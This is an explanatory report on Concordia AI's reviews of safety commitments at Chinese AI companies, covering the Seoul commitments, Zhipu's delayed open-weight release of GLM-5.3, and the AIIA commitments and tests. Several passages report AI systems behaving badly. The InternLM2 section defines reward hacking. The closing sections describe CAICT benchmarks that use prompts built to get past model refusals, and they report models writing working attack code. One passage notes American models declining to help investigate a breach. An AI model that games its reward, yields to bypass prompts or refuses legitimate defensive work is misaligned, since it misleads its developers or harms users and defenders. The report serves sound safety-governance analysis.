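# Concordia AI's reviews of safety commitments and self-governance at Chinese AI companies

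## Concordia AI and its first reviews of Chinese labs, 2023 to 2024

Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. Since October 2023 it has published reviews, mainly in English, of how China deals with severe risks from the most advanced AI systems. Part of each early review covers self-governance, meaning what companies and industry bodies do about risk that the law doesn't require. Chinese developers disclose little about this, so the reviews are a useful place to start, as long as readers keep in mind who wrote them and what sources they used.

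### The organisation

Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia AI. An older profile, GovAI's *Brian Tse*, uses the organization's former name, Concordia Consulting. Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he moved into AI governance, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a short biography for a conference in Singapore.

Concordia's funding sources are only partly known. In the first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1* (August 2023), Concordia described itself as independent, with no affiliation to or funding from any government or political group. It repeated this in its second big report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), and added that it had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It said that none of this consulting was related to the report, but it named neither the companies nor any donor, so readers cannot tell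 from this disclosure whether any of the developers under review was a client.

Concordia also advises the people it reports on. The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body overseen by government departments, had made it deputy chief expert of its safety governance committee, which the 2024 report rated the most active in the alliance on severe risks. In January 2024, Concordia finished a Chinese-language guide of more than 70 pages on best practice for Chinese institutions that develop advanced models, as it announced in *AI Safety in China #9*. This work probably helps it understand Chinese documents better than a foreign observer would, but it also gives it relationships to protect.

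Tse told the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, in May 2024 that the core aim of the reports was to inform readers outside China, who often knew very little about the work going on there. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng said in the same interview that China was more active on AI safety than many Western commentators supposed, and that international coordination was therefore more feasible. In the summer of 2023, when British officials were debating whether to invite China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, Concordia publicly argued for discussing AI risks with China there. These positions give Concordia some reason to look for good news, but its findings about companies are mostly unflattering, which makes them easier to believe.

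The first report, which is more than 150 pages long, came out on 23 October 2023, according to issue #4 of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The second, a 107-slide deck by Jason Zhou, Ng and Tse, followed on 14 May 2024. Between reports, Concordia maintains databases of policy documents and research papers and sends out the newsletter, which was still appearing in late October 2026. A new edition of the report came out in July 2026.

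### One Chinese term for safety and security

The reviews cover frontier AI, which Concordia AI defines as highly capable general-purpose models and narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. In May 2024, its examples of general-purpose models started at GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It excluded military systems and low-risk narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Frontier safety is work on the severe risks from frontier AI: help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

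The Chinese term 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*) covers both AI safety and AI security. Concordia reserves "safety" for protection against broad harm from AI systems, through accident or misuse, and "security" for protection of the systems themselves against attack and theft. A Chinese company that announces a committee or a benchmark for 安全 may be concerned with bioweapons or with leaks of customer data. Where the meaning is unclear, Concordia translates the term as "AI safety/security".

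Chinese rules on generative AI are mostly about content security, which means keeping a model's output free of illegal, toxic or politically forbidden material. In February 2024 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued a technical document on how to assess generative AI. It sets numerical requirements for content. For example, a developer must sample at least 4,000 items from its training data, and 96% of them must comply. The document also mentions deception, self-replication and use in cyberattacks or in biological or chemical weapons as long-term risks, but as Concordia AI pointed out, it contains no concrete measures for any of them.

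These tests have force because developers of public chatbots must register with the government. According to *AI Safety in China* (2025), Concordia AI's review of 2024, the developer runs its model against a bank of questions on the risks in the TC260 document and gives regulators access before release. Provincial and national authorities must then both approve. In *AI Policy in China*, an October 2024 talk, Ng said that regulators had so far concentrated on social stability and data security. She thought they could add questions about biological weapons to the same self-assessments if they became worried.

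A Chinese developer in 2023 or 2024 thus had a strong legal reason to test its models for forbidden content, but no comparable legal reason to test whether they would help with weapons. Industry researchers had a similar focus. In July 2023, a group from Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University published a benchmark of values for Chinese models. Concordia AI reported that the benchmark measured "safety" by the level of harmful or risky content in the models' answers.

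### The verdict of October 2023

In its first report, Concordia concluded that Chinese labs had "largely adopted a passive approach to self-governance of frontier AI risks." It based this on two main findings. First, many labs had issued ethics principles from 2018 onwards, but these were general and did not address the safety of frontier models. Second, some labs had described safety measures for the language models they released in 2023, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers people prefer when they compare several. But the evaluations that labs publicly reported mainly tested for truthfulness and toxic content, and barely covered dangerous capabilities such as hacking or designing pathogens.

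Both grounds concern what labs had published, so calling the labs "passive" requires an inference about their conduct. The inference is plausible, since a lab with an active programme on frontier risk would have had reasons to mention it, but the publications don't prove it. Ng restated the judgment to the Carnegie Council as a comparison, saying that Chinese companies were more passive than their Western counterparts, while the state-affiliated industry associations that coordinate between Chinese companies were much more active.

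### What developers had disclosed by May 2024

Seven months later three more developers had published details of their safety work along with new models, and Concordia AI went through each.

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, had released InternLM2 with a new variant of RLHF that it said would reduce reward hacking, where a model learns to score well in training without doing what its makers wanted. Concordia found no explanation in the technical report of how the lab measured the reduction. The report's benchmarks mainly tested performance, and none tested safety, although the lab's own researchers had built a safety benchmark. Concordia describes that benchmark, SALAD-Bench, in the same review as having more than 200 questions in categories that include biological and chemical harms, cyberattack and the writing of malware. Concordia does not say whether the lab tested InternLM2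 on these questions before release.

Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, defined safety narrowly in its paper on using RLHF in the ChatGLM family. The paper was mainly about getting the model to follow the user's intent, and "safety" in it meant avoiding harmful, toxic or controversial content. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, had said that he was working on "superalignment", which he described as aligning AI with human values and making it capable of self-reflection, but Concordia could find no public Zhipu research on it. In March 2024 the company's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed a statement by Chinese and Western experts on red lines that AI must not cross, including autonomous replication, assistance with weapons, and deception, but the RLHF paper had no test for these dangers. Later that May, Zhipu signed an international set of safety commitments at a summit in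 Seoul, too late to be included in the report.

DeepSeek disclosed the least. The company called alignment with human values its ultimate objective in the DeepSeek-V2 technical paper, but Concordia found few concrete measures to achieve it and no test of alignment against any safety benchmark.

The larger technology companies published reports about AI risk in general. Alibaba's, from December 2023, covered robustness, watermarking and ways of embedding human values in models. Tencent's, from January 2024, had a full chapter on value alignment and discussed how OpenAI allocated resources to it. Concordia AI knew of no earlier major report from a Chinese lab on such questions and took the two as a sign of growing understanding. That seems right, but the reports show little beyond that. According to the ChinAI Newsletter's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report*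 (2024), Tencent's report had co-authors at two universities and on the team behind Hunyuan, the company's own model. It shows that people close to the product had read the literature on severe risk, but not what they did to Hunyuan before release. Baidu's security team wrote a more practical article in April 2024 on red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. The article was mainly about content security and Chinese regulations, though it mentioned biological misuse when describing the tests on OpenAI's GPT-4.

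Published research is somewhat firmer evidence of what people were working on. Concordia AI counted a group as key to frontier safety if at least one senior researcher had led three or more relevant papers in about a year. Eleven groups qualified in May 2024. Most were at universities, and by Concordia's later count only two were in private companies. One of the two was ByteDance's Responsible AI team, which had worked on making language models "unlearn" unwanted material. Concordia noted that the researchers who did this work were based in the United States. By the end of 2024, Concordia counted 24 key groups, five of them in companies.

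The most exact claim in the review came from Ant Group, the financial technology company that runs the Alipay payment service. In December 2023 its senior vice president Ni Xingjun said that nearly 20% of the technical staff working on large models worked on ethics, and that the company had put people and computing power into assessing risks and building defences. Concordia AI wrote that outsiders could not verify this at the time. It noted in the claim's favour that Ant supplied all the lead authors for a standard on security tests for language models, which the World Digital Technology Academy published in April 2024. This is clear evidence that Ant had specialists, but not of how many it had or what share of the team they made up.

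The 20% figure is unclear in other ways. The headline of a Hong Kong news item of 22 December, 阿思達克's *螞蟻集團:大模型團隊將投入近20%人力建設科技倫理*, says the team "will" commit nearly 20% of its manpower, while Ni, in the text, gives it as the present share. Neither account gives the size of the team. "Ethics" could also cover much more than frontier safety. Tse told the Carnegie Council that China's official system of ethics review for science and technology dealt primarily with bias and privacy, with some attention to human control. If Ant used the word in a similar sense, only a fraction of the 20%, possibly a small one, would have been working on frontier safety. The figure was also a good one to announce at the time, because the investor Kai-Fu Lee had proposed that at least a fifth of researchers should work on safety, as Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, reported. Concordia AI concluded only that Chinese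 companies may have an incentive to improve their safety practices, though this could also be described as an incentive to be seen improving them.

### What public documents can establish

Ng told the Carnegie Council that the team looked at Chinese documents, speeches and surveys and selected the material relevant to frontier risks. For the labs, this material consisted of technical papers, corporate reports and public remarks by executives. The team also consulted experts in China to check that its account was accurate and complete.

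Such material is good evidence of what a company chose to publish. Anyone can check the DeepSeek-V2 paper for a safety benchmark, so if Concordia had overlooked one, the mistake would be easy to show. But the material can't rule out tests that a company ran and didn't disclose. In China, registration required developers to carry out safety assessments that their model papers did not have to mention. Those assessments were about content, so they don't show that companies tested for risks involving weapons or loss of control, but they do mean that a company's published tests can be a poor guide to all the tests it ran.

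Concordia AI did not always distinguish what labs disclosed from what they did. On one slide it wrote that the disclosures of Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu and DeepSeek revealed no testing for frontier risks, which the documents support. In the heading just before, it wrote that the same three "appear to have taken little action on frontier AI safety", a hedged inference from their silence. That may well have been true in May 2024, but the evidence for it is weaker, so the first statement is the better one to quote, along with its date. The missing disclosures mattered either way, because outsiders had no grounds to rely on tests they could not see.

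In May 2024 Concordia AI called internal ethics and governance practice at Chinese AI companies "largely a black box". Its review of 2024, prepared early in 2025, dropped safety practices in model development, which the 2023 report had covered, citing limited transparency. It focused instead on corporate commitments, the work of industry bodies and the opinions of company leaders. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, for example, the chief executive of Baichuan, a maker of language models, compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction.

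The early reviews are hard to read as a series because Concordia shifted its focus from the treatment of particular models to statements of intent. Some of the apparent progress from "passive" in 2023 to a list of pledges and worried executives in 2024 was real, since companies were now saying things in public that others could hold them to. But Concordia wrote that the implementation of the new commitments remained unclear and called it a critical question for 2025.

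## The Seoul commitments and Zhipu

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the list, which also included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Of the pledges that Chinese companies made in 2024, only the Seoul commitments had a deadline that outsiders could check. In its press release, the UK government noted that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had joined in the strictest promise, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

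The commitments are voluntary. The text names no body to check compliance and no penalty for failure, so outsiders depend on what the signatories publish.

### What a signatory promises

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs. Under the first, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models throughout their life cycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. The assessment has to consider how well the company's safeguards work against foreseeable misuse, and should also consider outside evaluations where appropriate.

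Under the second paragraph, a signatory sets out risk thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It explains how it chose them, gives specific examples, and monitors how close its models come to them. Under the third paragraph, it explains how its safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds, and under the fourth, it describes what it will do if a model reaches one. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model.

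The other four paragraphs support these. A signatory keeps investing in its ability to assess and reduce risk (V) and assigns people and resources to the work (VI). It reports publicly on how it carries out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal more sensitive commercial information than the public benefit justifies (VII). It also explains what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing its models and its compliance (VIII).

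To show that it had done all this, each company promised that by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, it would publish a safety framework setting out its tests, thresholds and responses.

Companies can define a threshold in many ways, including by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. But it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter issue on early 2025, the main difference between the Seoul text and the commitments that the AI Industry Alliance launched in China in December 2024 is that the Alliance's commitments put less emphasis on thresholds.

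### Three Chinese signatories and a missed deadline

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, mentioned the company's Seoul signature at a Beijing conference in June 2024. In its review of that year, Concordia AI took the signature, together with the domestic pledges, as a sign that Chinese companies were willing to make public commitments on safety. It was still unclear how they would carry these out, and Concordia pointed to the Paris summit as the deadline for the Seoul signatories.

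Two more Chinese companies, the large language model developers MiniMax and 01.AI, joined just before that deadline. MLex (2025) reported that they were among the additions when the British government updated the official list on 7 February 2025. With Zhipu, they make up the three Chinese signatories that Concordia counted in its newsletter. MiniMax and 01.AI had three days before the Paris summit opened, compared with almost nine months for Zhipu. Three days is too little time to write a serious framework from scratch, so their failure to publish one by the summit means little by itself.

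Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was "patchy". They did not give separate findings for each company or each paragraph of the commitments. The missing frameworks are enough to support the conclusion about Chinese signatories, though, because publication is the one promise that anyone can check without access to the company. Patchy compliance elsewhere means that Chinese companies were not the only ones to miss the deadline.

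As of early December 2026, none of the three appears to have published a framework since. A framework may exist that is hard to find, particularly if it is in Chinese on a company's own site. But a signatory with a framework would have good reason to cite it when releasing a model with dangerous skills, and the model card for GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August 2026, doesn't mention one.

Published test results are also scarce. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Zhipu and MiniMax, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results published at or before launch. The 3.6% figure is a harsh measure of compliance with the Seoul commitments,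 because many of the models must have been too old or too weak for the commitments to cover, but nine releases in almost six years is still very few. The figures also combine all nine companies, so they don't show how Zhipu or MiniMax did individually.

One likely reason is that Chinese regulators still concentrate on content and don't require any of this. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after China's main AI conference that summer, says Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter. A company with that attitude will put off a framework that Chinese regulators don't require. Several people told the Asia Society that American restrictions on computing power also leave the labs with less of it for testing. That might explain thin test results, but writing down a threshold takes very little computing power.

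### The share-offering documents

Zhipu and MiniMax had to disclose more about themselves when they sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* calls them the first two pure AI companies to go public anywhere. Before such a sale, securities law generally requires a company to publish a long prospectus covering whatever is relevant to investors.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*, from 2 February, lists the safety passages in these documents among its highlights, as "a new channel of visibility into AI safety narratives" at major Chinese developers. A statement in a prospectus deserves more trust than a remark at a conference because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading its investors. But a prospectus is about what could hurt the business, and a company can describe that risk at length without setting a level of danger at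 which it would stop. The documents therefore do not replace the framework that both companies had promised.

### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

In the summer of 2026 Zhipu, by then known abroad as Z.ai, had to decide what to do with a model that the company itself considered risky. Zhipu makes open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and the company cannot recall a model or enforce safeguards on the copies. It released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Nine days later Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported new concern among security researchers that advanced hacking skills were becoming much cheaper. On 8 July, three weeks after the release, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, finished an assessment that rated GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic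 model from February.

Zhipu handled its next model, GLM-5.3, differently. When it announced the model on 14 August, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it finished safety evaluations and strengthened the model's security, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In the meantime, only selected security partners would get access, in controlled environments.

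Zhipu's stated reason was the model's skill at hacking. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training, the further training that a developer applies to a base model. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu wrote that as it scaled up post-training, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected." According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so the company wanted this capability but got more of it than it expected.

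GLM-5.3's model card reports a larger gain in developing attacks than in finding security flaws. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, up from 77.2 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working attacks on real flaws, it scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 but still well behind the other two models. On a third test, ExploitGym, it solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2.

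Zhipu ran all three of these tests on GLM-5.3 itself. Two outside companies also ran benchmarks on the model, Proximal on software engineering and Artificial Analysis on professional work, but neither benchmark measures how dangerous the model is. The security partners are the only outsiders who might have examined the risks before release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the two weeks as a safety evaluation with vetted partners, but the model card includes no results from that evaluation.

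Zhipu also said that it had added several layers of protection. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect the service that Zhipu runs, but not a copy on someone else's computer unless that person installs them. Refusal training comes with the weights, but users can weaken it with further training. When it announced the model, Zhipu acknowledged on X that it would not be able to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

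noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights weren't yet available on two download sites on 18 August. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that they appeared on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. The DeepLearning.AI article gives the licence as MIT, which allows almost any use, but Cornelißen writes that it is not MIT. This makes little difference to the danger, since licence terms won't deter a criminal. The Hugging Face page has since shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month, along with dozens of modified versions.

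Concordia first commented within days of the announcement. Gabriel Wagner, its AI governance researcher, said that to the best of his knowledge no Chinese lab had ever publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. He took this as a sign that Chinese practice on open-weight risks was "becoming more sophisticated." On 10 September, Wagner and Erik Lindblad covered the release in Brief #28 of the Concordia AI newsletter, calling it a "staged model release".

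The first half of Wagner's comment is a careful factual claim, and the contrast with GLM-5.2 two months earlier confirms that something had changed at Zhipu. The second half generalises from one release by one company. "Staged" is accurate but a little generous, because the model went to a small group of partners and then, a fortnight later, to the whole world. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for this kind of work, and can keep that restriction for as long as they like.

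### GLM-5.3 against the eight commitments

GLM-5.3 probably falls under the Seoul commitments, which apply to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. By Zhipu's own figures, the model led on finding flaws and came within a point of the best score on one of the main coding tests. Even so, Zhipu could object that the model was well behind on developing attacks.

The comparison in the table is an inference from what Zhipu made public, and neither Concordia nor any other source named here has endorsed it.

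| Seoul commitment | Public record for GLM-5.3 | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before deployment | Zhipu measured cyber skills and announced two weeks of evaluation with partners. The model card has no results on safeguards, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control | Partly met |
| II. Set out thresholds | No published threshold | Not met |
| III. Explain how safeguards keep risk within thresholds | Zhipu described its safeguards in general terms, with no threshold to measure them against | Mostly not met |
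| IV. Set out a process for models that reach a threshold, and halt if necessary | Zhipu delayed the weights but published no condition for releasing them | Not met as written |
| V. Keep investing in risk management | Zhipu said it had added protections; spending unknown | Cannot tell |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | No details in the model card | Cannot tell |
| VII. Report publicly on implementation | Zhipu published cyber scores and the reason for the delay, but no framework | Partly met |
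| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Zhipu disclosed that partners had access; the model card has nothing on what they tested or found | Partly met |

The fourth entry is the most debatable. Zhipu noticed a jump in a dangerous capability and held back a product it wanted to ship until it had worked on safeguards. Thresholds are meant to produce this behaviour, but a company can publish one so high that no model ever reaches it. Zhipu may also have had an internal threshold. The seventh paragraph of the commitments allows it to keep some sensitive details from the public, although it would still have to share them with trusted parties such as its own government.

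Even so, a delay without a threshold published beforehand does not meet the commitment. The fourth paragraph refers to "pre-defined thresholds", and the second requires a company to set them out and explain them. On 14 August, before finishing the evaluation that was the reason for waiting, Zhipu announced that it would release the weights in two weeks, and it did so exactly two weeks later. It might have postponed again if the partners had found something alarming, but nobody outside the company knows what finding would have been alarming enough, or whether any would have been. Without that information, the delay is consistent with either a real safety check that had a good result or a fixed launch schedule with some testing along the way.

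Open weights make this gap more serious. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can withdraw access if it set a threshold too high and the model causes harm. Zhipu could not undo its release of GLM-5.3. It also needed to assess the risk of the model as people would have it, without screening or monitoring and possibly with the refusal training removed. Removing safeguards is a highly foreseeable form of misuse, so the first paragraph covers it. The model card gives no results for GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed.

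Zhipu's argument for releasing the model anyway was that defenders need it too. The company said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after American models declined to help. These benefits might justify accepting more risk from an open model than from a closed one. A safety framework would have been the place to make that case in advance and to state how much help to attackers Zhipu would accept in exchange.

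## The AI Industry Alliance's commitments and tests

The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) launched its AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024 with 17 companies. The signatories include Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments. The alliance also works on safety tests of Chinese models, which provide some evidence of how the models behave.

### An industry body close to government

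Four central government departments oversee AIIA. Its secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. Concordia AI noted in 2024 that some former CAICT leaders have become government officials. Companies therefore have more reason to answer a request from CAICT than one from an ordinary trade association.

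AIIA's voluntary pledges can also become law. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, describes a precedent from 2019 and 2020, when AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted a self-discipline pledge for the industry. Chinese regulators later used that work as the basis for their rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

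The alliance's Safety and Security Governance Committee has done more on frontier safety than its other groups. AIIA announced the committee in September 2023. By the following spring, the committee had published a safety benchmark, was working on a safety standard for coding models and a framework for managing AI risk, and was exploring a project on alignment. The older Policy and Law working group held a meeting on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in January 2024, and the alliance set up a working group on ethics in December 2023. Concordia advises the safety committee, which is a reason to discount its praise for the alliance a little.

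### What the companies promised

The 17 signatories include the large technology companies Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Ant Group, along with Volcano Engine, a subsidiary of ByteDance. DeepSeek and the three Seoul signatories also signed. The others are SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, the security firm 360, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is the most obvious company missing from the list.

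The English text from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024) has six commitments:

- **I. Organisation.** A company names a leader responsible for safety, sets up a specialised team and manages risk throughout development and deployment. It sets "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes appropriate precautions when it releases open-source models.
- **II. Testing.** Specialists red-team each model before release or update. For large models, the priorities are understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.
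- **III. Data.** The company guards against data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, and protects business secrets and user privacy.
- **IV. Infrastructure.** It monitors the hardware and software that its systems run on, tries to break into them and prepares for incidents.
- **V. Transparency.** It discloses its safety measures and tells the public about a model's capabilities, limits and risks.
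- **VI. Frontier research.** It studies the risks of new applications such as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and embodied AI, such as robots. The listed risks are bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements".

The list mentions loss of control only in those two words of the sixth commitment, and it doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons or assistance with cyberattacks. A company could satisfy the second commitment as written by red-teaming a medical chatbot for wrong dosages.

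### Compared with Seoul

Singer thought the Chinese text so close to the Seoul commitments, sometimes in identical words, that Seoul had probably inspired it directly. The resemblance is strongest on organisation and weakest on limits:

| Seoul commitment | Closest AIIA counterpart | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout the life cycle | I and II: life-cycle risk management, red-teaming before release | AIIA has no clause on outside evaluations |
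| II. Set out thresholds for severe risk | I: "risk baselines" | AIIA doesn't define a baseline or require companies to publish it |
| III. Explain how safeguards keep risk within thresholds | I: processes and measures to reduce risk | AIIA does not tie the measures to any level of risk |
| IV. Set out a response to each threshold, and halt if necessary | None | AIIA has no promise to stop |
| V. Keep investing in risk management | Preamble: continuous improvement | AIIA's wording is vaguer |
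| VI. Assign roles and resources | I: a responsible leader and specialised teams | AIIA is at least as specific |
| VII. Report publicly on implementation | V: disclose safety measures and risks | AIIA sets no deadline and requires no safety framework |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Preamble: oversight by "all stakeholders" | AIIA doesn't say how oversight would work |

The "baseline" in the first commitment is the closest thing to a threshold. In the Chinese text, companies promise baselines that fit "actual needs" (符合实际需求), which lets each company decide what those needs are. A baseline could be either a danger level at which work stops or a minimum score on a content test.

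Concordia AI found that the AIIA commitments share common ground with the Seoul commitments on transparency and foundational safety research. It described the main difference as one of emphasis on thresholds, which is mild given that the AIIA text has no promise to stop at all. Singer's explanation is that Beijing wants AI to strengthen the economy and may find red lines too restrictive, especially after the damage done by its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

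The Chinese text goes further on data and infrastructure. It also covers open-source releases, which matters because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. But the "appropriate" precautions it mentions for these releases could range from a licence condition to withholding the weights.

Concordia called the pledges "the strongest collective position yet on AI safety by Chinese industry", while noting that they were voluntary and unenforceable. The description is fair as far as who signed, since no earlier pledge on AI safety had brought in so many of the leading Chinese developers. But companies may have been more willing to sign because the pledges required little of them.

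### Follow-up and the 2025 revision

CAICT followed up by asking signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations, so that it could compile best practice. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which are safety frameworks of the kind the Seoul signatories had promised. Concordia read the request as a sign of serious intent.

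The result went online in July 2025 as brief summaries of 43 practices, about seven for each commitment. In its *Special Edition* (2025) on that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Concordia AI called the disclosures "relatively generic", with little detail on what individual companies did. CAICT had asked for the right information, including evaluation datasets, but outsiders could not use the answers to check any one company.

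In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on AI safety governance published in January 2026, CAICT says that 22 companies had signed the commitments and that 18 had disclosed practices in July 2025. The report doesn't list either group, but only five companies had joined the original 17 signatories, so at least 13 of the 17 must have disclosed practices. CAICT also suggests that the industry could use sandbox tests and outside partners to make sure the disclosures are true and the measures work, which implies that nobody had yet checked them systematically.

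On 26 July 2025, CAICT and several partners presented a revised version of the commitments at the Shanghai conference. The text carried the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The first five commitments stayed the same in substance. The sixth became broader, and a new seventh covers international exchange on identifying and reducing risks, along with public education and access to AI.

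The new sixth commitment in CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) calls for more work on the misuse of AI "in frontier fields" and for preventing misuse in high-risk scenarios. Concordia saw slightly more focus on frontier safety but noted that the text doesn't define the frontier risks and no longer mentions agents or embodied AI. The new version is somewhat better on misuse, but it is somewhat worse on loss of control because it dropped the phrase "uncontrollable elements", the only specific reference to anything like that risk.

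The commitments are vague even though Yu, whose institute had just released them, was aware of specific risks. At the same session, he warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, which the commitments do not mention.

### Did DeepSeek drop out?

Accounts conflict on which companies support the revision. Concordia reported that Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin had joined the original 17 companies. In AI Frontiers, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote that DeepSeek and some other key companies were "conspicuously absent" from the second round.

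They were most likely describing different documents. The five newcomers appeared on a website for the commitments that AIIA had launched in 2024. Adding them to the original 17 gives the 22 signatories that CAICT counted in January 2026, so DeepSeek almost certainly remained on that list. CnAISDA launched the revised text in the name of its own members, and its founding members were universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. CAICT's announcement does not list companies that signed the revised text. DeepSeek's absence from that text is therefore weak evidence that it refused to sign or had withdrawn from its earlier promise.

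Moonshot had still not joined, and the newcomers add little on frontier safety. Honor and Vivo make phones, ZTE makes telecoms equipment, and Sangfor and Qi An-Xin are cybersecurity companies.

No further revision seems to have followed by late October 2026, judging by the headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter since May. But AIIA returned to agent safety in early February 2026, when 13 companies signed a separate set of commitments on it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. When officials later issued a series of security warnings about OpenClaw, a popular agent program, AIIA began collecting good practices from the cloud companies that host it and testing their security.

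### What the tests measure

CAICT and AIIA launched their AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. Testers ask a model questions, some disguised or worded to get around its safeguards, and count how often its answers are unsafe. CAICT says that more than 30 organisations took part and that the benchmark has over a million test items in three areas: legal and political red lines, data security, and social ethics. The early version mostly covered content and data security. It also tested whether a model demanded rights and whether it showed hostility to humanity, which it treated as signs of AI "consciousness". These two tests don't measure whether a model can help someone do serious harm.

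In July 2025, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It built the tests by turning code fragments from real open-source projects into risky tasks and adding techniques for getting past a model's refusals. The full set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the results that CAICT published that November. People without expertise who asked for code from a description got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks. When asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7% of the time. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

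These figures measure safeguards more than maximum skill, so a model that readily writes simple malware can score worse than a more capable model that refuses. Still, the tests covered a severe risk that is missing from the commitments, and three companies that had signed the commitments seven months earlier did badly.

Readers can't tell which company did worst. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results in its report. Only four models got one of the two better ratings, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high risk. The totals don't show whether any of Zhipu's four models or DeepSeek's two were, because all of either company's models could have been among the four with better ratings.

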